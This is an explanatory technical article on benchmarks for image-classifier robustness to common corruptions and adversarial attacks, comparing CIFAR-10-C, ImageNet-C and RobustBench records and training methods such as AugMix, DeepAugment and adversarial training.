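# Robustness to common image corruptions on RobustBench: progress on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

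## How the corruption benchmarks and RobustBench measure robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers train it on labelled photographs and usually judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Pictures from real cameras may be noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. A common corruption is a change of this kind that no attacker has chosen, and a classifier is robust to it if the change lowers its accuracy only slightly.

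*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the two usual tests of robustness to common image corruptions. A year later, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) presented a public website that ranks classifiers on such tests. The site has separate rankings for adversarial attacks, in which someone who knows the model searches for a small change to the picture that makes the model fail. The site labels both kinds of result "robust accuracy", although they measure different things.

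### The test images

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are built from two existing image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet is harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually use its 50,000 validation images as the test set.

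The "C" versions are altered copies of those test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote software that imitates 15 types of corruption, in four groups. They also supply one extra type per group for researchers who need corrupted images while developing a method.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
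| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, scatters wrong-coloured pixels over the image. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

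Each corruption type has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to destructive, giving 75 altered versions of each test image. CIFAR-10-C therefore has 750,000 test images. The four extra types bring the total to 950,000, the figure given in rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C*. The official download, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), stores the 10,000 test images at each severity in turn.

Where possible, the software also varies a corruption within one severity level, so that no two images get the same fog. According to the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise researchers to use the stored files rather than generate new corruptions, which means every model is tested on the same images. The stored ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

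Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to state it clearly if they do. The benchmarks are meant to estimate how well a classifier handles corruptions that were not in its training data, and a model trained on these 15 could score well but still fail on new ones. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other blurs.

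The rule permits any other training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. It doesn't limit how similar a training distortion can be to a test corruption. Uniform noise, for example, looks much like Gaussian noise, which is in the test.

### Average case and worst case

Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, and let P stand for the probability that a statement holds for an image drawn from the test distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions c:

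average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

For adversarial robustness they give a minimum over small changes δ, where b is a budget that limits the size of the change:

minimum over δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

RobustBench applies the minimum to each image. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every change within the budget, and adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that pass. A classifier that recognises a dog in 70 of its 75 corrupted versions scores 93% on that image under the average, but under the worst-case rule the image counts as wrong if any permitted change causes a misclassification.

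The average is easy to compute. The evaluator runs the model on the 75 altered versions of the test set and counts the correct answers. A second run gives the same result.

Computing the minimum is infeasible for models of realistic size, because there are too many changes to try. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by up to eight whole steps, it has up to 17 possible settings, and the number of candidate images has more than 3,700 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it.

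Evaluators attack the model and count the failures they find. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes this bound too high. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true robust accuracy, and RobustBench does not report it.

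The corruption score has no such problem with search, but it is exact only for the 15 types in the set. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights corruptions by how often they occur in the world, whereas the benchmark weights each type equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the related objection that an estimate of robustness depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. In that paper, two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. If the three noise types overlap, the benchmark counts a method's improvement on noise three times.

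### What RobustBench accepts and how it scores

RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each dataset and each kind of change. On the main adversarial leaderboards, the attacker may alter every colour value in the image by up to a fixed limit. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 limit equals eight steps on the original 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. Another CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the combined (Euclidean) size of all the changes to 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale.

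The attacks come from AutoAttack, a package of four that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many published defences had proved weaker than reported. Two of the attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the error, and adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. The settings are the same for every model, and a picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. For all but one of 49 models without random components, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

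An automatic test of this kind can itself be fooled, so RobustBench restricts entries in three ways:

- The classifier's gradients must not in general be zero.
- It must give the same answer every time it sees the same picture.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies.

Croce and colleagues argue that designs outside these limits often hamper gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. They accept that the limits may discourage some research, and say they will lift them if reliable tests for such designs appear. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model, though an entry without the model can be listed temporarily as unverified.

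Even for models that meet the restrictions, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. One model had a reported adversarial accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks, and RobustBench marks such entries as possibly unreliable. RobustBench also publishes any lower figure that outside researchers obtain with better attacks.

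For corruptions, RobustBench simply averages accuracy over all corruption types and severities. We call this average "corruption accuracy" below. RobustBench's three restrictions don't cover training data, so the ban on training with the test corruptions comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol.

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, because attacks on the full set would take too long. The corruption test uses the same 5,000 images, each in 75 versions. Until May 2022, the evaluation code resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that already had the right dimensions. When Croce and colleagues removed that step, the ranking of the top two entries changed.

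The two "robust accuracy" columns in their tables can differ widely. A WideResNet-28-10, a common type of network, reaches 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, but its corruption accuracy is 73.46% and its adversarial accuracy is 0.00%.

### Mean corruption error

Most papers on ImageNet-C report a different number, the mean corruption error (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 56.5% of images on average when only the brightness changes, and 92.3% under impulse noise. The mCE uses AlexNet's errors to measure how hard each corruption is.

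Write E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error for one type is

CE(c) = ( E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) ) / ( A(1,c) + … + A(5,c) )

and the mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), by custom multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

A model can lower its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on all pictures, clean ones included. To separate that from robustness proper, Hendrycks and Dietterich added the relative mCE, which counts only the rise in error above the clean error. With Ē(c) and Ā(c) for the averages over the five severities,

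relative CE(c) = ( Ē(c) − E(clean) ) / ( Ā(c) − A(clean) )

and the relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types, times 100.

The following approximate example uses RobustBench's ImageNet figures for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use as a baseline. All errors below are 100 minus the accuracy in the tables of Croce and colleagues.

| | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) | Rise (points) |
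|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.28 | 60.52 | 37.24 |
| AlexNet | 43.76 | 78.88 | 35.12 |
| ResNet-50 divided by AlexNet | | 0.767 | 1.06 |

The first ratio matches the mCE of 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50, and the second is close to their relative mCE of 105.0. The rise in the last column is the corruption gap, which is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy, so the relative mCE roughly compares a model's gap with AlexNet's.

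The match is only approximate because the table divides one average by another, whereas the mCE averages 15 ratios. Dividing the averages gives more weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet does worst. In the mCE, a one-point improvement on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as a one-point improvement on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is that much smaller. In the relative mCE, it counts nearly four times as much. Two models with the same corruption accuracy on RobustBench can therefore have different mCEs. RobustBench's smaller sample of images also adds a slight difference.

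On average, ResNet-50 does clearly better than AlexNet on corruption error but slightly worse on relative corruption error, which led Hendrycks and Dietterich to conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. Under elastic transformations, for example, their figures put the average error rate at 64.6% for AlexNet and about 55% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors, but its error rate rises about 31 points from its level on clean images, compared with 21 points for AlexNet. ResNet-50 therefore has a corruption error of 85 and a relative corruption error of 146 for this type.

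The relative measure can also make a poor model look robust. A classifier that guessed at random among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE would be zero. Relative mCE therefore means little without the clean error. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, DenseNet-121, a network with denser connections between its layers, has a lower mCE than ResNet-50, at 73.4, and a relative mCE of 92.8. Clean accuracy cannot explain that improvement, because DenseNet-121's clean error is slightly higher than ResNet-50's, 25.6% against 23.9%.

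## What the leaderboards show about the pace of progress

Image classifiers got better on corrupted images for years before researchers trained them to handle corruption. Between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50 in 2015, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE did not improve. Across the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compared, those with similar clean errors also had similar corruption errors, so most of the improvement came from better accuracy on all images.

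A few newer designs already did better. ResNeXt-50, whose layers split into parallel paths, has a clean error only one point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2, a relative mCE of 80.1 and a clean error of 21.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected still larger networks of this type to do even better.

### Records on corrupted images

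The tables below give the main record entries since then, dated by first publication where possible because conference dates can be months late. For example, RobustBench lists AugMix, a method that mixes several altered copies of each training picture, under a 2020 conference, but OpenCodePapers' *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a list of mCE results, dates it to 5 December 2019.

On CIFAR-10-C the records are:

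| First published | Entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 73.46 | 21.32 |
| Dec 2019 | AugMix | 95.83 | 89.09 | 6.74 |
| Apr 2021 | Adversarial Augmentations | 94.93 | 92.17 | 2.76 |
| 2021 | CARD-Deck | 96.56 | 92.78 | 3.78 |
| Feb 2022 | NoisyMix (tied) | 96.73 | 92.78 | 3.95 |

AugMix accounts for most of the rise. It scores 15.6 points above ordinary training, and only about one of those points comes from higher clean accuracy. AugMix still scores 88.82% on a different network, WideResNet-40-2, so the choice of network matters little here. CARD-Deck, an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, raised the AugMix record by 3.7 points, and no listed model has beaten that score.

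ImageNet-C has a longer history. The last column estimates relative mCE from the corruption gaps, as in the ResNet-50 example above.

| First published | Entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption gap (points) | Approximate relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.24 | 21.12 | 35.12 | 100 |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 76.72 | 39.48 | 37.24 | 106 |
| Nov 2018 | Stylized ImageNet | 74.98 | 45.76 | 29.22 | 83 |
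| Dec 2019 | AugMix | 77.34 | 49.33 | 28.01 | 80 |
| June 2020 | DeepAugment | 76.86 | 52.90 | 23.96 | 68 |
| Feb 2022 | NoisyMix | 76.90 | 53.28 | 23.62 | 67 |
| Apr 2022 | DeiT-B | 81.38 | 67.55 | 13.83 | 39 |

The approximation is good enough for this purpose. For ordinary mCE, it gives 64.2 for AugMix and 68.8 for Stylized ImageNet, close to the published values of 65.3 and 69.3 that OpenCodePapers lists.

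After 2015 the pattern reversed. From ResNet-50 to DeiT-B, accuracy on corrupted images rose 28.1 points. Higher clean accuracy explains only 4.7 of those points, and the other 23.4 came from a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. The networks of 2012 to 2015 had not narrowed this gap.

About half of that rise came in a single step, though. The four records from Stylized ImageNet to NoisyMix all use ResNet-50 and together added 13.8 points in a little over three years. Two months later, DeiT-B, a transformer (a network that compares patches of the picture with one another), added 14.3 points. The leaderboard has no ordinarily trained DeiT-B for comparison, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from the network and how much from its training.

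### Records under adversarial attack

The adversarial leaderboards have more entries and a steadier climb. The last column below is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy.

| First published | Network and additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.10 |
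| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10, extra images | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.16 |
| Oct 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra images | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.23 |
| Mar 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra images | 92.23 | 66.56 | 25.67 |
| Feb 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| Apr 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
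| Oct 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 | 33.34 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 | 30.32 |
| Sep 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76 | 47.60 | 26.16 |
| Feb 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 19.36 |
| Dec 2023 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 18.94 |

The latest ImageNet record is hardly a record at all. The test uses 5,000 pictures, so a lead of 0.12 points is six pictures.

Some sources give higher figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds a filtering step to models that are already robust, as the most robust entry on both datasets, with AutoAttack scores of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench also reports the result of a stronger attack, which approximates the gradient of the added step and lowers the score to 73.10%. MeanSparse's best known figure on ImageNet is 58.92%, and neither of these lower scores is a record.

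### Points gained and errors removed

Which kind of robustness improved faster depends on the unit of measurement. The next table compares a strong early entry on each leaderboard with the current record.

| Leaderboard | Accuracy (%) | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.09 to 92.78 | 3.7 | 34% | Two years or less |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 59.53 to 73.71 | 14.2 | 35% | About five years |
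| ImageNet-C | 49.33 to 67.55 | 18.2 | 36% | A little over two years |
| Adversarial ImageNet | 38.14 to 59.68 | 21.5 | 35% | About three and a half years |

On CIFAR-10, the error rate on corrupted images fell by about 19% a year, compared with 8% a year for adversarial images. Both error rates fell by nearly the same proportion overall, but the one for corrupted images did so in less than half the time. Adversarial accuracy rose almost four times as much in percentage points, but corruption accuracy had less room to rise because AugMix already misclassified only 10.9% of corrupted images.

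The contrast is weaker on ImageNet, where neither score is near its maximum. Each score rose by about 20 points, cutting errors by about 35%, and the corruption record again improved somewhat faster.

These shares depend on the starting entry. If the starting point is a model with ordinary training instead of AugMix, the record model on CIFAR-10-C makes 73% fewer errors. The record model for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 makes 53% fewer errors than the 2017 model.

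Comparing each model's robust accuracy with its clean accuracy shows the difference more clearly. On CIFAR-10-C, the corruption gap fell from 21.3 points to 3.8, so CARD-Deck classifies corrupted images almost as accurately as clean ones. The best adversarial entry is still 20 points below its own clean accuracy. However, the gap is a poor way to rank models because it ignores how accurate they are. Adversarial Augmentations, for example, has a smaller gap than CARD-Deck but classifies fewer corrupted images correctly.

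### Clean accuracy over the same years

Bunzel also collected the best clean accuracy published up to each year, whatever the network or training data:

| Year | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.57 | 80.62 |
| 2019 | 99.37 | 87.54 |
| 2020 and 2021 | 99.50 | 90.20 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 99.50 | 91.00 |

The 2018 figure for CIFAR-10 is too low. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training scores 94.78%, and Bunzel's own list of network baselines gives 96.0% for the same architecture. The yearly records come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and its surviving list has only about 20 entries for CIFAR-10. The apparent jump of almost six points in 2019 is mostly due to missing entries.

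On ImageNet, robustness to common corruptions and to adversarial attacks improved proportionally faster than clean accuracy between 2019 and 2023. The best clean error fell from 12.5% in 2019 to 9.0% in 2022, a reduction of 28%, while the best error on ImageNet-C fell by 36% between December 2019 and April 2022. Between 2020 and 2023, the best clean error fell by only 8%, while the best adversarial error fell by 35%. On CIFAR-10, clean error had almost no room to fall.

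Different models hold these records, and the most robust ones are not the most accurate on clean images. DeiT-B is almost ten points below the ImageNet clean record. The loss of clean accuracy is more systematic among adversarially robust models. The 98 such CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined average 12.0 points below the best clean model and 7.6 below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the averages are 17.9 and 8.5 points. Corruption training doesn't seem to lower clean accuracy. With AugMix, ResNet-50 scores 77.34% on clean ImageNet pictures, slightly more than the 76.72% it reaches with ordinary training.

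### Forecasts and limits for adversarial accuracy

Adversarial CIFAR-10 is also one of the few robustness tests with a public forecast. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected adversarial accuracy to reach 70.4% by the middle of 2022, but the record at that point was still 66.56%, set in March 2021. It passed 70.4% in February 2023, about eight months late. On the other three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and video, progress was faster than forecast.

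Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could take it. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, in seven grades of realism. They then fitted the model's loss under attack, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, to this formula:

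L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become.

The fit implied that the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third as large, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, reached 71.59%, about one point above that record. Training with more compute produced the 73.71% entry.

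The long-range prediction is much less encouraging, because accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model used a little over 10^21, about a billionth as many. This extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it covers only one dataset, one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues call for a more efficient method, which would change the estimate.

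Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the plateau was real. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model had got wrong. If people are assumed to get all the other pictures right, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the misclassified pictures invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Without those, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

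If the real maximum is about 90.5%, improvements in the record between 2019 and 2024 removed 46% of the avoidable errors, compared with 35% if the maximum is 100%. The 90.5% estimate is rough because the people in the study had all worked on the paper, and attacks on weaker models may spoil fewer pictures.

### Missing entries and unequal comparisons

The corruption leaderboards are small and old. Croce and colleagues' Model Zoo, a collection of downloadable models, has 17 models for CIFAR-10-C and 12 for ImageNet-C, compared with 76 and 30 for the main adversarial tests. The public CIFAR-10-C page lists 23 models. Six of them are not in the Zoo, including NoisyMix and Adversarial Augmentations, which rank second and third. A reader who used only the Zoo would miss the April 2021 record and think most of the progress after AugMix came later than it did.

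The newest ImageNet-C entry is from April 2022. CIFAR-10-C has a few entries from later in 2022, but they are adversarially trained models that score about 80% or less. The adversarial leaderboards received new models until 2024, the date of the newest RobustBench model that Bunzel found. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 73.71% model first on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues' code repository was last updated in about early 2025, according to a snapshot.

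A flat record since 2022 may mean only that nobody has submitted a better model. The ImageNet-C list lacks the large pretrained models that hold the accuracy records on clean images. It also has few methods that adapt to corrupted images while classifying them. RobustBench excludes some of these because it bans optimisation during classification.

Successive records also differ in more than the training method. Following a single network through the adversarial CIFAR-10 list reduces this problem. WideResNet-28-10 scored 59.53% in 2019, and its best listed score is now 67.73%. This gain of 8.2 points removes 20% of the errors, while the overall record rose by 14.2 points, which removes 35%. Larger networks, and the data and computing power to train them, probably account for much of the difference.

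Even then, the models differ in training data. The 2019 model used extra images from outside CIFAR-10, and the later one used 20 million synthetic images. Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data because it clearly raises both clean and adversarial accuracy. The mark does not cover most synthetic images, so RobustBench lists the 73.71% model as having no extra data and includes its 300 million synthetic images in a note.

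Small differences in rank mean little. The preprocessing fix of May 2022 swapped the top two ImageNet-C entries. NoisyMix leads DeepAugment on that leaderboard by only 0.38 points, which is too little to count as progress on a sample of 5,000 images.

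## Experiments with data augmentation and other training methods

AugMix produced the largest single gain on CIFAR-10-C. It is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. Because the benchmark's rules forbid training on the test corruptions, AugMix uses other, harmless changes. It combines them at random, so the network rarely trains on the same alteration twice and has little chance to memorise it.

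### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from simple operations such as rotating, shifting or posterising a picture (posterising reduces the number of colour levels). For each training image x, the procedure has three steps:

1. Build three chains. Each applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations to x in a row.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and average the three results pixel by pixel with those weights.
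3. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blend the average with the original: m·x + (1 − m)·(average).

With the default settings, every set of weights and every value of m is equally likely. A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, but averaging and blending keep the result closer to the original while still producing varied images.

The procedure runs twice per image. Let p be the class probabilities that the network gives for the original, and p₁ and p₂ those for the two altered copies. Training minimises

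L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

where L is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. With M = (p + p₁ + p₂) / 3,

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = ( KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ) / 3

KL(p‖M) is the sum of p·log(p/M) over all classes, and JS is zero when the three predictions are identical. Training uses the label only for the original image, and the network has to give the altered copies the same prediction as the original.

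The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that uses a search algorithm to find the augmentations that most improve clean accuracy. To avoid overlap with the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They also used no noise or blur.

They then tested the parts separately on a WideResNet-40-2:

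| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 |
| Mixed chains, with the consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 |

Random variety in the augmentations alone accounts for 9.9 points of AugMix's 15.7-point reduction in error. Mixing lowers error by another 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 points with it, so the gains from mixing and the consistency loss overlap little. The experiment does not separate the effect of averaging the chains from that of blending the result with the original image. AugMix lowered the average error across four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5%.

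On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Applying a single random augmentation chain to each image lowered mCE only to 76.1, so mixing and the consistency loss mattered more here than on CIFAR-10.

AugMix's mCE of 68.4 is 12.2 points better than its baseline of 80.6, but Hendrycks and Dietterich had published 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with different code. Against that older baseline, the gain would be 8.3 points. The AugMix model on RobustBench is better than the one in the paper, with an mCE of about 64 or 65. That is again a gain of around 12 points over RobustBench's own ResNet-50, which scores about 76.7.

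### DeepAugment

DeepAugment, described in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020), distorts each training image by passing it through an image-to-image network while randomly changing the network's weights and activations, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The paper used two such networks, one built for image compression and one for increasing resolution. The resulting images have odd colours, smears and textures, but the object usually stays recognisable. The classifier then trains on the clean images and both distorted sets.

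With ResNet-50, DeepAugment alone has an mCE of 60.4 and a clean error of 23.3%. Adding AugMix lowers the mCE to 53.6 and raises the clean error to 24.2%. RobustBench appears to list DeepAugment alone, since the entry's clean error is 23.1% and its corruption accuracy of 52.90% corresponds to an mCE of about 60. The combination would have a corruption accuracy of roughly 58%, more than four points above NoisyMix, the best ResNet-50 on the leaderboard, so the leaderboard understates how robust researchers could already make this network in 2020.

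A newer comparison suggests that data augmentation should produce at least some images close to the originals. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tested AugMix, DeepAugment and several other methods on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of image style. Every method that produced some images close to the originals beat ordinary training overall, while a style-transfer method that produced none brought no gain.

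RobustBench's entries for Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of artworks, fit this pattern. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs scores 39.92% on ImageNet-C, barely above the 39.48% for ordinary training, while one trained on both repainted and original photographs scores 45.76%. These comparisons don't prove that closeness is the cause, because the methods also differ in other ways.

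### Gains from the network

A larger network can reduce corruption error as much as a better training method. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers and measured mCEs of 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5. Going from 50 to 500 layers lowered the mCE by about as much as AugMix did on ResNet-50.

The later record-setting methods use different networks and training. CARD-Deck, the CIFAR-10-C record, comes from Diffenderfer and colleagues' *A Winning Hand* (2021), which compresses networks and combines several of them. In Croce and colleagues' tables, the best single compressed network scores 90.94% and the ensemble 92.78%. For a second version, labelled "Binary", the scores are 88.32% and 90.15%. Combining networks adds about 1.8 points in both cases. The best single network beats the best AugMix entry by 1.9 points, but the leaderboard has no uncompressed network with the same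 training, so the effect of compression is unknown.

The effects of architecture and training can be roughly separated for the DeiT transformers of Tian and colleagues (2022). *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports 55.5% on ImageNet-C for a small vision transformer without special corruption training and 41.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Tian and colleagues' smaller model, DeiT-S, scores 62.91% on RobustBench.

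If the two transformers are comparable, the network and its usual training recipe add about 14 points, and Tian and colleagues' training adds another 7 to 10. The latter is a range because Mintun and colleagues generated the corruptions afresh instead of using the stored files, and their ResNet-50 scores 2.4 points higher than RobustBench's. Moving from DeiT-S to the larger DeiT-B adds another 4.6 points.

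### The mixed effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training, which alters the training images with attacks on the model, usually helps on CIFAR-10-C. The best such entry on RobustBench, a large WideResNet with extra training images, scores 88.23%, compared with 73.46% for the smaller ordinary model.

Severe fog reverses the result. In a 1,000-image example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model classifies 74.4% of the foggiest images correctly, while three adversarially trained models score between 22.0% and 38.8%. The 2019 WideResNet trained with extra images gets 31.1%.

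Adversarial training can also lower average accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09%, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained model loses less accuracy under corruption (32.6 points against 37.2), but it starts from a clean accuracy eight points lower.

Part of the explanation is the strength of the attacks in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different limits on how far the attack could change each colour value:

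| Training | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5 |
| Attacks up to 1/255 | 82.7 |
| Attacks up to 8/255 | 73.8 |

The usual limit for adversarial robustness, the 8/255 used in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 test, is a poor choice for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the clean accuracy lost with stronger attacks. They chose the settings by scores on the test corruptions, normally a serious flaw, but choosing them on the validation corruptions led to the same results.

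Training with such small attacks helps against corruptions that change the picture at least ten times as much. Training with random noise is less reliable. In an image with thousands of colour values, random noise of a given strength nearly always has the same total size. A network trained only on this noise becomes good at handling that size, but does worse when the noise is weaker or stronger. Attacks can have any size up to the limit, and Kireev and colleagues found no such overfitting when training with them.

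Standard adversarial training helps much less on larger images. It raised corruption accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 47.5% to 48.4% at best. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the image. Adding this variant to AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the ImageNet subset.

The frequencies that make up an image partly explain the failure on fog. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that noise mostly disturbs fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, which helps against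 noise but hurts performance on fog.

Yin and colleagues checked this by training a WideResNet-28-10 with a filter on its input that removes fine detail. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise and from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur, but it fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Adversarial training produces a similar pattern, but this model was trained without attacks.

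The theory clearly fails for fog, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which carry most of the content of natural images. More varied training avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast operations, reached 94.6% on fog.

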